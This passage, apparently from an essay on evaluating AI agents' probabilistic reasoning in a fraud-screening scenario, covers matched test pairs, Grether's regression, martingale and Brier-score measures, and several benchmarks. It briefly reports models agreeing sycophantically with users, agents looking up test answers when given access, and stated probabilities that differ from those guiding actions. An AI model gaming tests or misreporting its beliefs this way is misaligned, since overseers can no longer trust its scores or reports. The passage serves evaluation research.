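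An agent could pass many of these pairs by changing its answer whenever a number changes, so the test also needs pairs in which the correct answer stays the same. The hardest ones change both base rates together. If a classifier with a slope of 1 was calibrated on the stream it now scores, a score of 0.90 means a 90% chance of fraud whether the stream contains 2% fraud or 20%. An agent that lowers high scores more when fraud is rarer will fail these pairs.

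In other pairs, the tester changes the vendor's name, writes "20 in 1,000" instead of "2%", or reports the same score twice from identical calls. The tester can also change facts irrelevant to fraud, such as the vendor's number of employees.

Tests that change the source of an opinion need more care, because an opinion can be evidence. If the user adds, "I think this one is fraudulent," the agent may be right to raise its probability somewhat, since the user may know something. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) addressed this problem in measuring sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. It compared responses to a prompt with no opinion, a prompt that attributed an opinion to an unnamed third party, and a prompt that attributed the same opinion to the user. The difference between responses to the last two isolates the effect of the user. In the mail room,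 the third party should be a colleague with the same access to information as the user.

A language model's answers vary from run to run, so the tester should repeat each item and treat a difference within a pair as real only if it exceeds that variation.

### Grether's regression

Pairs show whether an agent fails, and a regression over many items shows how. Grether (1980), in *Bayes Rule as a Descriptive Model*, tested whether people ignore base rates and found that inexperienced or unpaid subjects did, while the evidence for others was less clear. Economists still use a model named after him. Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Who is More Bayesian*, apply a version of it to experiments in which people or language models judge which of two bingo cages a sample of balls came from:

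stated log-odds = c + β × (log likelihood ratio) + α × (log-odds of the base rate) + error

An ideal agent has c = 0 and α = β = 1. If α is below 1, the agent underweights the base rate, and if β is below 1, it underweights the evidence. The regression can reveal these faults even when the agent's choices are correct. The people in these experiments achieved more than 96% of the best possible success rate, although many of them weighted the base rate or the sample wrongly.

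*Represented but misread* (2026) applies similar reasoning to language models that judged texts after being told a base rate. In models without post-training, the stated base rate moved the log-odds in the right direction but by only 6% to 51% of the ideal amount (an α of 0.06 to 0.51). Post-trained models gave more extreme log-odds in response to both the texts and the base rate. The tester should therefore compare α with β. An agent with a value of 2 for both balances the base rate and the evidence correctly but is overconfident.

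For classifier scores, the regression needs another term, γ × (log-odds of the reference base rate). The table gives the coefficients for four kinds of agent when the slope is 1.

| Agent | β (evidence) | α (base rate of the stream) | γ (reference base rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Finds the likelihood ratio but neglects the base rate | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies the score | 1 | 0 | 1 |
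| Corrects every score as if the reference base rate were 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The reference base rates in the test have to vary. If they were all 50%, their log-odds would all be zero, so the last column would have no effect and the agent that corrects every score would look ideal. The scores have to vary too. If every item had a score of 0.90 and a slope of 1, a higher reference base rate would always come with a lower likelihood ratio, and the regression couldn't separate their effects.

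The tester can check the method on agents with known faults. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models Grether's equation with chosen values of α and β and had them judge evidence from historical criminal trials. Large models could approximately follow the equation, but small ones needed training. If the tester tells a large model to use an α of 0.5, the regression should return a value near 0.5.

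### Accuracy and cost for three agents

The table shows two further measures for the original matched pair, the expected Brier score and the cost regret, each averaged over the two versions. Cost regret is the extra expected cost of the agent's action compared with the best action. As before, a false alarm costs 20, a missed fraud costs 80, and nobody is available to check messages.

| Agent | Answers | Actions | Brier score | Cost regret |
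|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 15.5%, 90% | Deliver, block | 0.111 | 0 |
| Copies the score | 90%, 90% | Block, block | 0.388 | 2.2 |
| Always corrects from 50% | 15.5%, 15.5% | Deliver, deliver | 0.388 | 35 |

The two faulty agents have the same Brier score because each is wrong by the same amount in one version. But the agent that always corrects has about 16 times the regret, because it delivers a message with a 90% chance of being fraudulent, while the copier blocks a message when delivering it would have been only slightly better. With different penalties for the two errors, the copier could do worse, so the tester should vary the penalties.

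Like the training data, the test should include real scores for labelled messages. The exact probability for these messages is unknown, so the tester has to compare the agent's estimates with outcomes, which takes more data. For example, if the true probability is 15.5%, an agent that reports it has an expected Brier penalty only 0.018 lower than one that reports 2%. The tester would need about 115 such messages before this difference was twice its standard error. The tester should also repeat the real-data part with random numbers in place of scores, because random numbers alone improved agents' results in one of the experiments described earlier.

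### How firmly an agent holds its estimate

Two agents can give the same probability but need to revise it by different amounts when they see the same new evidence. Suppose both estimate that 15.5% of messages scored 0.90 are frauds, one from 9 frauds in 58 investigations and the other from 90 in 580. The company then investigates 16 more such messages and finds eight frauds. Pooling the counts raises the first agent's estimate to 23.0% and the second's to only 16.4%.

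Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, developed a way to measure this. They call a model's current prediction the *content* of its belief, and the number of new observations that the prediction is worth its *weight*. They gave nine open models evidence about a coin and then showed them new flips, usually 16. By varying the share of heads in the old evidence and in the new flips, they could estimate how strongly each affected the final prediction:

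prediction = c + a × (old share of heads) + S × (new share of heads)

weight = (number of new flips) × a / S

An ideal observer who has already seen 64 flips counts the share in those flips four times as much as the share in 16 new ones, so the old share's weight is 16 × 4 = 64.

How much weight the models gave the evidence depended heavily on how the researchers presented it. When the models answered without reasoning, they counted 64 flips as 20 to 53 observations if the flips were written out one by one, and as 9 to 151 if they were summarised as counts. Models with 397 billion parameters came no closer to 64 than those with 8 billion. The wording of the question also mattered. The largest model counted a summary of 64 flips as 9 observations when asked for the expected number of heads in 100 tosses, and as 25 when asked about the next toss. When three of the models reasoned first, they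 wrote down the counts and added the new ones, and they counted 64 flips as 58 to 67 observations in either form.

Another test pair gives the agent either a record of individual outcomes or just the counts. Its answer should be the same in both cases, before and after new evidence. An agent that handles thousands of messages will often replace old outcomes with a summary in its memory. The note "about 15% of these are fraudulent" omits the amount of evidence, while "9 of 58" includes it, provided the agent uses the counts in its calculation. Li and colleagues tested only coins, so the test should measure whether agents handle fraud outcomes in the same way.

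A related benchmark, *BayesBench* by Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), follows models' beliefs as evidence arrives over several turns of a conversation.

### Updates that nobody should be able to predict

If an agent expects its probability to rise after the next piece of evidence, it should raise the probability now. Bayesian beliefs therefore form a *martingale*, which means the expected next belief equals the current one.

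Take the message with a 15.5% chance of fraud, and suppose the agent is about to search for the letter in which the supplier announced its change of bank. As before, such letters precede half of honest requests and one fraud in 50. The agent has a 43% chance of finding a letter, which would lower the probability to 0.7%. If it finds none, the probability should rise to 26.5%. The average is

0.43 × 0.7% + 0.57 × 26.5% ≈ 15.5%

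An agent that lowers its estimate when it finds a letter but leaves it at 15.5% when it doesn't would fail this test.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea into a regression of each change in belief on the belief before it. Bayes' rule predicts a slope of zero. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones tend to fall further, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. They found it in many models that reasoned about forecasts, contested opinions and the acceptance of academic papers. Where the truth was known, more entrenchment was associated with worse Brier scores. The test needs no labels, so a company could run it on an agent's ordinary work.

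Measurement noise can distort the result. If the agent's stated belief happens to be too high the first time, the next one will probably be lower even if nothing has changed. Suppose true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and random errors in the answers have one of 0.1. A perfectly Bayesian agent would then have a slope of

−0.1² / (0.2² + 0.1²) = −0.2

and would seem to overreact to evidence. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, corrected for this bias and still found that five leading models overreacted to new data when choosing experiments. In the mail room test, the tester could ask for the initial probability twice in separate conversations, then use one answer to calculate the change and the other as the predictor. If the errors are independent, they no longer create a false slope.

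The martingale test is useful only alongside the other tests. An agent that never updates its beliefs passes it. A negative slope can also come from starting beliefs that were too extreme, such as copied scores of 0.90, even if the agent updates correctly afterwards.

### Learning probabilities from examples

Simulated worlds can also provide exact answers. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses three, in which a program decides each outcome and then writes a memo that leaves out some of the causes. The questions are whether a journal or conference will accept a paper, whether an AI worker hid a secret letter in a file name, and whether a company will default on its debts. Because the researchers wrote the rules of each world, they can calculate the exact probability for every memo. They use the KL divergence to measure how far a model's answer is from that probability.

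The prompt omits these rules and the base rates. In the main comparison, the prompt included 25 memos with their outcomes, and each model had to learn from them. Every memo also contained eight irrelevant details, such as the month of submission.

Dai and colleagues compared eight typed decision models, including Jev, with eight generative models. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the true probabilities in the peer-review world, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest in the other two. Decision models were usually better value. More examples didn't always help. In the peer-review world, going from zero to 50 examples lowered Jev's average divergence from 0.248 to 0.203 but raised GPT-5.6 Luna's from 0.199 to 0.411.

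ProbabilityBench tests the probabilities a model produces itself, so it doesn't measure how well an agent uses another model's score. Its base rates are much higher than the mail room's, at 21% for defaults, 24% for accepted papers and 50% for hidden letters. If 2% of messages are fraudulent, a sample of 25 would contain no fraud about 60% of the time, so the mail room test would need far more examples or a record of past investigations.

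The exact probabilities also make cheating detectable. When Dai and colleagues gave agents access to the test answers, some reached perfect accuracy by looking them up. But their average accuracy, judged against the true probabilities, was below the best achievable from the memos.

### Textbook problems

Models may pass a test because they recognise a familiar puzzle. In Mu and colleagues' bingo-cage tests, GPT-3.5 often ignored the base rate, and GPT-4 usually chose the right method but made algebra mistakes. By early 2025, OpenAI's o1 was nearly perfect. A developer would learn little about current models from a new test built from such problems.

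The recalibrated half of the matched pair partly guards against this, because a model that matches the question to the base-rate fallacy and applies the standard remedy will get that half wrong. The tester should also use unfamiliar settings and avoid words such as "prior" and "base rate". The tester should keep some items hidden until the developer has finished adjusting the agent, because in the study of static analysers, most of the gain from a better prompt disappeared on new code.

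### Stated probabilities and actions

An agent's stated probability may not be the one that guides its actions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability reflected all the information the model had used, also knowing the model's action wouldn't help predict whether the patient had the condition.

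The action contained extra information in all 16 combinations of model and medical task, though in some combinations the improvement in prediction was indistinguishable from zero. Adding the action reduced the prediction error by about 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout, so the gap was small for the stronger models. Akke and colleagues likewise found a correlation of 0.76 between the beliefs in models' written reasoning and those implied by their choices.

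The tester can infer the probability an agent acts on by varying how bad each kind of error would be, which changes the threshold for acting. Sun and colleagues asked for decisions at nine such thresholds and looked for the point where a model's decision switched. If an agent in the mail room blocks the message at a threshold of 10% and delivers it at 20%, it acts as if the probability were between 10% and 20%, even if it states a different one.

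The tester can locate an error in the stated probability by asking the agent for each input to Bayes' rule, a method used by Atwell and colleagues. Suppose the agent correctly reports that the base rate is 2% and that 45% of frauds and 5% of honest messages score 0.90, but puts the probability of fraud at 60%. It has understood the documents but combined the figures wrongly. If it instead reports 90% because it thinks almost no honest messages score 0.90, it has misread the documents.

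### Figures the agent has to find

A prompt that states both base rates tests whether the agent can read and do arithmetic. In a real company, the share of fraud might be in a log of past investigations, and the vendor's reference base rate might be in a technical document or not written down at all. The tester should put the figures in such places and record whether the agent looks for them before it answers.

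Some items should omit the reference base rate but let the agent buy it from the vendor. In the earlier calculation, knowing the base rate was worth 3.8 for the current message if the 50% and 2% versions were equally likely before the score arrived. An agent that will use the base rate only once should therefore pay 1 for it but not 5. The test should include both prices, because most models in Chu and Huang's benchmark bought needless tests, and an agent that always buys the base rate would get full marks if the price were always 1.
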